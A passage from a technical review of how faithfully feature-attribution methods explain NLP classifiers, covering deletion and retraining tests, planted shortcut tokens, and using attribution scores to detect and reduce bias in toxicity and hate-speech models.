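They argue that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but that a network's output on inputs unlike its training data depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Deleting the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in training. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The training data doesn't determine the mask token's probability, so "superb" scores 0.05 if the mask token happens to get 0.90, and 0.85 if it happens to get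 0.10.

This seems to be the better argument, and it applies equally to attribution methods that delete words. It also implies that some ways of removing a word are worse than others. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared how much the models' accuracy fell. It fell least when they used the mask token or stopped the network from attending to the removed words' positions. With BERT on SST-2, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using the mask token. Averaging over plausible replacement words, which should produce the most natural texts, regularly left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method.

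### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem by retraining the model on the damaged inputs. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They masked the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest attribution scores in every text, trained a new model on the masked texts, and compared its performance with that of a model trained on texts with random tokens masked. If the attribution had found important words, the first model should do worse.

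Redundant words can spoil this comparison. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might use only "great", so a faithful attribution would give "liked" a low score. But once "great" is masked, a retrained model can use "liked" and do just as well. Madsen and colleagues therefore recomputed the attribution with each retrained model before masking the next 10 per cent of words, so that "liked" would be masked soon after "great".

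They summarised each result as a percentage. Zero means that the attribution was no better than random masking, and 100 means that the first masking step destroyed everything the model could learn from the words. Some of the results were:

| Dataset and network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB, LSTM | 3.1 | 32.5 | 29.8 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 25.4 | 35.1 | – |
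| Sentence pairs, LSTM | 18.7 | −13.9 | 36.5 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 50.7 | 56.7 | – |
| Artificial stories, LSTM | 73.0 | 25.9 | 77.7 |
| Artificial stories, RoBERTa | 34.0 | −27.9 | – |

On the sentence pairs, integrated gradients did worse than random masking with one network and was the best method with the other. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that nobody can recommend one method for all text. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and they thought the extra computation was rarely worthwhile.

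Attention weights had been in dispute since 2019. Many networks combine their tokens in a weighted average, and the weights look like a ready-made attribution. As Madsen and colleagues recount, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that the weights are unfaithful, because they correlated poorly with gradients and with single-word deletion, and because very different weights could produce the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had set those different weights by hand, and that the network might never produce them from real text. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients may themselves be unfaithful, so when attention and gradients disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. In the retraining test, attention was among the best methods on most datasets,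 although it had been less comprehensive than gradients in the *ERASER* results.

Retraining tests a new model at each step, so the result describes a type of network on a dataset rather than a particular deployed model. It also requires attributions for the whole dataset at every step, which Madsen and colleagues considered infeasible for SHAP. Masking can also reveal the label. If an attribution marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, the word will be masked there, and any "bad" still visible suggests a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

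### Training on masked inputs

Another response is to train the model from the start on texts with missing words, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words.

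The deletion scores also changed. Comprehensiveness, in percentage points, was:

| Dataset | LIME, normal training | LIME, masked training | Integrated gradients, normal training | Integrated gradients, masked training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs | 82.2 | 75.3 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 52.0 | 36.3 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Medical trials | 47.6 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| Fact-checking | 33.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
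| Reading comprehension | 39.8 | 28.6 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

Hase and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the originals, since deletions that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the model has never seen such texts. That is probably part of the reason, but they also trained the new models to give the right label from a few scattered words, which should make any model less dependent on the words an attribution picks. The drop therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much of the original score came from the model's reaction to damaged text. The order of the two methods did not change on any of the five datasets, so the objection seems to apply more to the size of the scores than to this ranking.

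Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, in the other half. They used a statistical test to look for signs that the masked texts were still out of distribution for the model, which earlier work had not done. On RoBERTa and 16 datasets, attribution methods that use masking became consistently more faithful, and were generally more faithful than the gradient methods.

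Unlike retraining, this approach tests the model that people will actually use. But the developer has to plan for it, and an outsider can't apply it to an already trained model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters built by Guide Labs, a company that makes interpretable models. The model learns by filling in masked tokens. A token's score is the change in the output's logit when a mask replaces the token. This is the deletion method of 2016, but because Steerling-8B is trained on masked text, masks are an ordinary part of its input.

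Using a mask that the model saw in training may bring back a problem found with input marginalization. A model trained to fill gaps treats a mask as a hidden word and can often predict what it is, so masking a predictable word might change the output very little even if the model uses that word. Training on masked texts makes the model's response to a gap less arbitrary, but it leaves open whether a gap should represent a missing word or a hidden one.

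### How much text remains

The *ERASER* measures treat every word above the cut-off alike, whether its score is 0.9 or 0.4. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed deleting words partially. A token with a score of 0.8 loses each number in its embedding with probability 0.8 in the comprehensiveness test, and keeps each number with that probability in the sufficiency test. They hoped this would also keep the text closer to the training data than full deletion does.

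They checked how often each measure rated a real attribution above random scores for the same text. The improved measures raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Chance would give 0.5 if there were no ties, so even these were poor at distinguishing real attributions from random scores, assuming the real attributions were more faithful.

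Partial deletion also makes the amount of remaining text depend on the scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested the language model Llama on IMDB reviews and found that random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores got 0.132 on their version of sufficiency, where higher is better, and integrated gradients got 0.089, because the random scores kept more of the review.

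Their correction raises every score to the same power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words. For instance, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 without changing their order. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and combine the results.

With this control, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both language models that Huang and Chan tested. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. A method that Huang and Chan introduced in the same paper had the best average on both models. They acknowledge that the correction equalises the amount of text but doesn't make it more natural.

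Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the models need the surrounding words to do the task at all or because the attributions misranked the most important words.

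## Tests that plant a known shortcut, 2018–2022

An attribution may do badly in a deletion test because it is wrong or because the model reacts oddly to text with missing words. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by comparing the attribution with words they already know the model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way with classifiers that used at most ten words. Neural networks are harder to restrict, so later researchers instead altered the networks' training or input texts.

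### Documents stitched from several sources

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled the sentences in a test set and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. Networks trained on ordinary texts then classified the hybrids. If a network labelled a mixture of newsgroup posts "electronics", its evidence probably lay in the sentences from electronics posts. An attribution therefore counted as a hit if its highest-scoring word came from one of those sentences.

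This method leaves every sentence intact and doesn't rely on people to mark the important words, which they may get wrong. For example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network probably learns it as a sign of electronics. In one post, relevance propagation highlighted the name, but the human annotator had not marked it.

The shares of hits for two of the five network types were:

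| Method | Yelp reviews, LSTM | Yelp reviews, convolutional | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

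LIMSSE is a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It fits its linear model to stretches of one to six consecutive words instead of texts with words removed at random.

On the Yelp reviews, the L2 norm did about as well as choosing a word at random. Poerner and colleagues think this is because the norm has no sign. A hybrid that the network classifies as positive usually contains some complaints, and a strongly negative word in a complaint can also have a large gradient. The hybrid test therefore puts unsigned scores at a particular disadvantage, although they had done well in several deletion tests.

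In another experiment, networks predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, and an attribution counted as correct if its top word was the verb's subject. When an LSTM predicted correctly, relevance propagation found the subject 86 per cent of the time and LIMSSE found it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for always choosing the last word before the verb. LIMSSE's six-word samples often could not include both the subject and the end of the sentence, so it tended to highlight any noun with the right grammatical number.

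Both experiments rest on an assumption about which parts of the text the networks use, and it can be wrong. A positive review may contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history", "few" is a good clue that a plural verb will follow. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that such cases make the absolute figures unreliable but consider the comparison between methods valid.

### Planting a token

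Bastings, Ebert and colleagues at Google, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, which first appeared in 2021 and was formally published in 2022, wanted firmer knowledge of what a model used. They added nonsense tokens to its vocabulary and trained it on examples in which those tokens determined the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
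- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The researchers made each example by taking a text from a real dataset, inserting the tokens at random positions and changing the label if necessary. In a summary of the work, they call the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". When the shortcut is an ordered pair, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labelled negative, but the sentence keeps its positive label if only "zeroa" is inserted. The training data included such decoys so that a model could not predict the label from one token alone.

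Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in SST-2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, enlarging each dataset by 20 per cent. They trained a BERT model and an LSTM on each combination of dataset and shortcut, then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts that all contained it, every model was at least 99.7 per cent accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50 per cent accurate on these texts, so they could not predict the label from the other words. Training with the shortcut reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by less than one percentage point on average.

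An attribution's precision is the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one when the shortcut is a single token and the top two when it is a pair. This measure is fair to methods that define contribution differently because it depends only on rank. Suppose a pair lowers the logit by 4 and neither token has any effect alone, so that F(a,b) = −4ab. Deletion and gradient times input give each token −4, LIME with halving weights gives −2.67, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value give −2. The scores differ in size, as they did for "not good", but every method ranks the two tokens equally.

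### Precision on BERT and LSTMs

The ranges below cover the three datasets. "Pairs" combines the token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts. All the gradient methods explain the logit.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, pairs | LSTM, single token | LSTM, pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
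| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline (unknown-word token for the LSTM) | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.14–0.47 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

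On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was clearly the best method, although it is one of the simplest. Averaging the components of the same gradient instead reduced precision to about 0.4. With averaging, a single token planted in IMDB reviews ranked first in 41 per cent of them, but its average rank was 132, probably around the middle of the ranking. It must therefore have ranked far down the list in many other reviews. The sign of the mean is probably close to arbitrary, which would put an influential token at the top in some reviews and near the bottom in others.

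The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. On BERT, when the shortcut was a single token in IMDB reviews, precision was 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens, which normally fill the unused space after a short text. The lowest precision was 0.10, when the shortcut was an ordered pair in SST-2, the baseline was padding, and the probability was used instead of the logit. Using 1,000 points along the path instead of 100 made little difference.

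With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine cases. This may be because one of BERT's first operations rescales each token's vector to a standard spread. Shrinking the vector before this step changes nothing until it reaches zero, so the points along the path would add no information. Gradient times input measures the effect of this shrinking, which would explain why it also did so badly. If this is right, the completeness check should reveal the problem, because the scores would add up to almost zero whatever the model's output.

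LIME found single tokens almost every time, provided it had enough samples. On the Wikipedia comments, its precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. It was less reliable on pairs, perhaps because of how it samples. If each word has an even chance of being kept, only a quarter of the samples contain both planted tokens. In the rest, the model classifies the text by its ordinary words, so LIME assigns importance to those words too. Low precision would then partly reflect a correct description of how the model treats the altered texts rather than the original.

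LIME's precision also depended on the token it substituted for removed words. With the token-in-context shortcut in SST-2, its precision on BERT was 0.88 using the unknown-word token and 0.62 using the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the unknown-word token, unlike the mask token, appeared in BERT's training data for the task.

On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, while the L2 norm's precision fell to 0.37 on the Wikipedia comments. For two-token shortcuts, the L2 norm's precision was about 0.5, mostly because it ranked one token highly and the other much lower.

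That could be partly due to the model. The test texts always contained the complete shortcut, so a model that used only the first planted token would also have had 100 per cent accuracy. The decoys in the training data should have discouraged this, but a test set with decoys would have shown whether they did. Gradient times input had a precision of 0.92 on ordered pairs in SST-2, which suggests that both tokens usually did affect the LSTM.

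In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge both indicated the label. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre. Because training does not guarantee that a network uses a planted feature, they prefer to set the weights by hand. This removes the doubt about what the network uses, but produces a network that nobody would deploy.

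### Whether a method is faithful in general

Given these results, a claim such as "gradients are faithful" is too vague to be true or false. It needs to specify at least the network, how each gradient is reduced to one score, and the kind of shortcut. Even "the L2 norm of the gradient is faithful" is true for BERT but not for the LSTM. A claim about integrated gradients also needs to specify the baseline.

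A method that finds an easy shortcut can fail on a harder one. On the LSTM with IMDB reviews, gradient times input had perfect precision when the shortcut was a single token but only 0.35 when it was a token in context. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a test with single tokens is not enough to recommend a method.

Published failures also need careful interpretation. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, also looked for planted tokens in SST-2. According to Bastings and colleagues, they found them only 12 to 13 per cent of the time because they used the mean. A reader who knew only the methods' names would have concluded that gradients and integrated gradients cannot find even one planted token in BERT.

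Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for measures of how faithful a method is for a particular model and task. A planted shortcut provides one, but it shows only whether a method finds the right tokens, not whether it gives them the right sign or size. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment on only one trained model, so the table does not show how much the figures would vary after retraining.

### Forcing a model to use the shortcut

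Even when a planted token determines the label, other words may still contribute to the score. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) ruled this out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by first giving the training examples random labels. The original content is then unrelated to the label, so a model can do better than chance only by using whatever the researchers add.

One text experiment used 12,000 beer reviews with randomly assigned labels. Every article was changed to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in the others. The resulting classifiers were more than 97 per cent accurate, which they could have achieved only by using the articles. Yet over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3 per cent of the attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. On this task, a reader who treated attention as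 an attribution would have missed the words the classifiers relied on.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some of the words and classify the text from those alone. In most cases, the models selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review indicated the label, and the models often selected articles from the other half too. The extra articles didn't harm the prediction, but they would have misled anyone trying to understand it.

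Zhou and colleagues tested gradients, LIME and SHAP only on photographs of birds with planted changes such as a watermark or a blur. None consistently gave nearly all the attribution to the altered region. The methods were also better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence, even when a model used the absence to choose the other class. Heat maps over text have the same problem, because a missing word cannot be shaded.

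They advise doing a "dry run" before explaining a real model. The developer trains another model that has to use a known feature, then checks that the chosen method highlights it. This takes extra training, but it tests the exact configuration the developer plans to use.

### Language models

Ding and Koehn, in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021), studied models that predict the next word, without planting a shortcut. As in Poerner and colleagues' agreement experiment, they assumed that a model predicts a singular verb because of singular nouns and a plural verb because of plural ones. An attribution passed if it scored at least one noun of the predicted number above every noun of the other number, whether or not the prediction was correct. To exclude other influences on the choice of verb, they replaced the model's last layer with one trained to predict only singular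 or plural.

The pass rates below are for sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text. A method that chose nouns at random would pass about half the time.

| Method | LSTM | QRNN | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

(A QRNN combines features of recurrent and convolutional networks. BERT is a Transformer.) The best method again depended on the network. It also depended on the dataset, since SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients on the LSTM in the other three datasets.

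Ding and Koehn regard this as a test of plausibility, because a model may not follow the grammar. They therefore also trained a smaller model to imitate each original and compared the two models' attributions. On artificial sentences about gender, SmoothGrad passed the noun test 98 per cent of the time for the LSTM, but its scores correlated at only about 0.1 with those for an imitation with one layer fewer. This shows that a good result for one network is little evidence about a slightly smaller one, though, as with Zafar and colleagues' retrained twins, a low correlation does not prove that the attributions were wrong. Ding and Koehn advise testing the specific model of interest and found no clear trend with size that would make this unnecessary.

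### Planted tokens and real faults

Bastings and colleagues modelled their shortcuts on faults that others had found in real classifiers. Toxicity classifiers rely too much on words for social groups, and models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another rely too much on negation. Sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB may largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "7 out of 10". The meaning of a rating depends on several tokens, their order and their context, since a lone "7" could refer to something else.

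But "zeroa" means nothing outside the experiment, and the complete shortcut always gives the right label, whereas a real shortcut usually competes with other evidence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB and took 100 test reviews that contained a numerical rating. Removing the rating changed 9 per cent of the predictions, and replacing it with the opposite extreme changed 38 per cent. The rating influenced the model, but most predictions stayed the same even after the larger change.

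In those reviews, the gradient ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens 64 per cent of the time, and integrated gradients did so 78 per cent of the time. These figures are not precision as Bastings and colleagues define it, because when no number was in the top five, the method may have missed a number the model used, or the model may have relied on the rest of the review. Researchers plant shortcuts to remove this uncertainty, but planted shortcuts lack much of what makes real ones hard to find.

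Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, call the earlier planted shortcuts "extreme cases" and test a more realistic one. They used actors' names instead of nonsense tokens and trained GPT-2 to classify short extracts from IMDB reviews. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, which involved 72 of the 24,862 reviews. Putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews reduced accuracy from 84 to 54 per cent. The model therefore relied heavily on the name but did not always follow it. LIME separated this name from random names better than integrated gradients did.

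These experiments all concern shortcuts that consist of particular words. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) extended the search to the examples in a language model's prompt, masking each token to measure its effect, but this method also finds only particular words. Other shortcuts are relations between words. For example, a model may decide that "The banker is in a tall building" implies "the banker is tall" because every word in the second sentence also occurs in the first. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that a heat map can highlight all of those words and the reader may still not notice the overlap. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating their protocol for shortcuts of this kind instead of assuming the same methods will work.

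A developer can also make attributions misleading on purpose, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) cites such adversarial cases as one reason to doubt explanation methods.

Finally, researchers who plant a token know what to look for, but a developer with an unfamiliar classifier sees only a ranked list of words. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found that, on images, attributions did not reliably reveal shortcuts that nobody already suspected.

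## Using attributions to find and correct faults in a classifier, 2016–2022

Researchers also searched models trained on ordinary data for faults that nobody had planted. They had to draw conclusions about a whole model from attributions for many separate inputs. Some then used the attributions to correct the model.

### Models that ignored most of the question

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to study three question-answering models, one each for photographs, tables and paragraphs. Their baseline was an empty question with the photograph, table or paragraph unchanged, so only the words of the question received scores.

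For one photograph, the model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. The model still answered "very" when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and even when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

"Did the Model Understand the Question?" (2018) tested a model that answers questions about photographs. It counted how often each word had the highest attribution score in a question, then deleted all but the most frequent of these top-scoring words from every question. With "color" as the only remaining word, the model kept just over half its original accuracy. Most of that came from guessing from the photograph, since the model kept 44.3 per cent of its original accuracy with no words at all.

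The attacks are better evidence. Mudrakarta and colleagues began every question with a phrase that added nothing to it but contained words with high attribution scores. For comparison, they did the same with phrases made of low-scoring words.

| Phrase added before the question | Accuracy on photographs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
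| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| Correct with all three phrases above | 19.0% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| Correct with all three low-scoring phrases | 46.9% |

Any extra phrase might confuse a model, but high-scoring phrases lowered accuracy far more than low-scoring ones. The result for tables was similar. Two high-scoring phrases lowered accuracy from 33.5 to 5.6 per cent, and four lowered it to 3.3 per cent, while two low-scoring phrases lowered it to 27.1 per cent.

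The table model also had a fault that could not be seen from its accuracy. It answers a question by choosing a sequence of operations on the table. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it chose "first", which takes the top row. This gave the right answer only because the table listed nations in order of medals. On a version of the test set with altered tables, the model's accuracy was 23 per cent.

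For the paragraph model, the researchers used attributions to predict whether an existing attack, which adds a distracting sentence to the paragraph, would succeed. They expected it to fail if the added sentence contained no high-scoring noun or adjective from the question. In 1,000 cases, 63 per cent of the attacks they expected to fail did so, compared with 40 per cent of the others. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) later made a similar prediction for each question. Predictions based on the best attribution methods were correct about 70 per cent of the time, roughly 10 points better than those based on the model's confidence.

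In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME did not help students predict a model's answers about film reviews. Mudrakarta and colleagues had an advantage over those students because they pooled scores from a whole dataset and could run the model to check each guess. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) applied the same approach to models meant to answer blind people's questions about photographs.

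### Pooling the scores

Local explanations can be combined into a model-level one by counting top-scoring words, by selecting examples as SP-LIME does, or by averaging each word's score over all the texts that contain it. Liu and Avci (2019) averaged scores this way in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, for a network that flagged toxic comments on Wikipedia. The average integrated-gradients score was 0.272 for "gay" and 0.085 for "homosexual", compared with −0.002 for the whole vocabulary. These scores are shares of the predicted probability of toxicity, so "gay" added about 27 percentage points on average.

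The network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085, a difference that is hard to explain except by bias. The average alone doesn't prove bias, since some comments use "gay" as an insult.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, averaged each word's attribution scores for a BERT model trained to detect hate speech. The 20 highest-scoring words included slurs, but also "jews", "mosques", "islam" and "mexican" and, more surprisingly, "nitrous" and "niro". The last two begin with the same two letters as the slur at the top of the list, and BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the model may have been responding to a shared piece. Without such a list, probably no one would have thought to test "nitrous".

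Averages also hide interactions between words. In the invented sentiment model, the Shapley value of "good" is 2 when the word is alone and 0.5 in "not good". If "not" precedes a fifth of its uses, the average is 1.7, which makes "good" look like simple praise. If-then-else rules can express such combinations, and Alishahi and colleagues describe a method from the 2018 workshop that derives them from a network's most important features.

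### Penalising scores during training

Once a developer knows that a model relies on the wrong feature, an attribution can become part of the training objective. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty on the gradients of features that a person had marked as irrelevant:

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d [ A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk ]² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

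Here p_nk is the probability that the model gives class k on example n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, so the first term is the ordinary training loss. A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter in example n and 0 if it may, so the second term grows when the output responds to a feature marked 1. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the weights θ small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

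Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary. They penalized the gradients of log probabilities because this worked best in practice. In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability itself almost vanishes when the model is confident, so a penalty on it would have little effect on those predictions.

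In one test, each handwritten digit had a grey square in a corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 55 per cent accuracy on the test images. When training penalised reliance on the squares, accuracy rose to about the 96 per cent reached by a network trained on digits without squares. The experiments that used features marked by a person covered only images and tables, not text.

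Liu and Avci applied the idea to words, with integrated gradients in place of the plain gradient:

L = L_class + λ Σ_i (a_i − t_i)²

L_class is the ordinary loss, a_i is the score of word i for the toxic class, and t_i is its target score. The target was 0 for a list of identity terms such as "gay" and "lesbian". For every other word, the target equaled a_i, so the word's score added nothing to the loss.

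They tested the network on real comments and on sentences made from templates, such as "I am ___" (not toxic) and "You are a moronic ___" (toxic), with each identity term filling the blank. The table gives two measures of bias. The false-positive gap adds up how far each identity term's false-positive rate is from the overall rate, and the false-negative gap does the same for the rate at which the network misses toxic sentences. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance because only about a tenth of the comments were toxic. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the network flags.

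| Training | Accuracy, real comments | F1, real comments | False-positive gap, templates | False-negative gap, templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.728 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 95.7% | 0.739 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| One placeholder for all identity terms | 93.9% | 0.607 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on attributions | 95.8% | 0.752 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
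| Ordinary, then a short period with the penalty | 95.5% | 0.720 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The penalty almost eliminated the gaps without reducing accuracy. The placeholder eliminated them too, but discarded information that the network needed. The effect was much smaller on real comments that contained identity terms, with false positives falling from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent of comments. Liu and Avci say that these comments are a poor test of the penalty because they share the bias of the training data, but they acknowledge that the templates are artificial. They also point out that their network gives too little weight to an identity term when someone uses it as an insult. Computing integrated gradients at every step increased the training time from 1 minute to 30.

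Kennedy and colleagues wanted a hate-speech model to use words such as "Muslim" together with their context. They used a form of deletion that replaces a word w with padding and also varies the words around it:

φ(w) = average of [ s(x) − s(x without w) ] over different neighbouring words

L = L_class + α Σ φ(w)², summed over the listed words in the text

Here s is the logit for hate speech minus the logit for its absence. Averaging over different neighbouring words leaves mostly the effect that the word has regardless of context. The penalty therefore discourages the model from treating "Muslim" as hateful in itself, but leaves it fairly free to learn that certain combinations of words are hateful.

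"Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation" (2020) trained BERT on posts from the social network Gab and then ran it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained words from a list of terms for social groups. The paper assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so every article that the model flagged counted as a false positive. The reported figures are averages over ten training runs.

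| Training | F1 on Gab | False positives on news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Listed words removed | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Penalty on plain deletion scores | 64.1 | 10.6% |
| Penalty on φ, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Penalty on φ, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The stronger penalty more than halved the false positives and lowered F1 by about one point, well within the variation between runs. Removing the words worked about as well on the news articles, but the model then found only 60 per cent of the hateful posts on Gab, compared with 69 per cent under the stronger penalty. On sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, false positives fell from 7.7 to 4.6 per cent, and F1 hardly changed.

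The evidence that these corrections are real comes from the models' outputs, not from the attributions, because training a model on attribution scores might improve only the scores. In both studies, however, the researchers already had a list of suspect words. Liu and Avci built on earlier work on bias in toxicity classifiers, and Kennedy and colleagues took their list from the largest weights of a logistic regression.

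### Faults that nobody suspects

In a 2022 study of unsuspected shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues trained image networks to rely on a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue switched its prediction to the associated class for more than 85 per cent of other images, and as sound if each cue did so for less than 10 per cent.

They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The explanations were SmoothGrad heat maps, scores for concepts chosen in advance, or lists of influential training images. The median ratings were:

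| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people were not warned, none of the three kinds of explanation led them to reject the faulty model, and Adebayo and colleagues call all three ineffective. That seems slightly too harsh, since people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. But a middling rating would probably not stop a company from releasing the faulty model.

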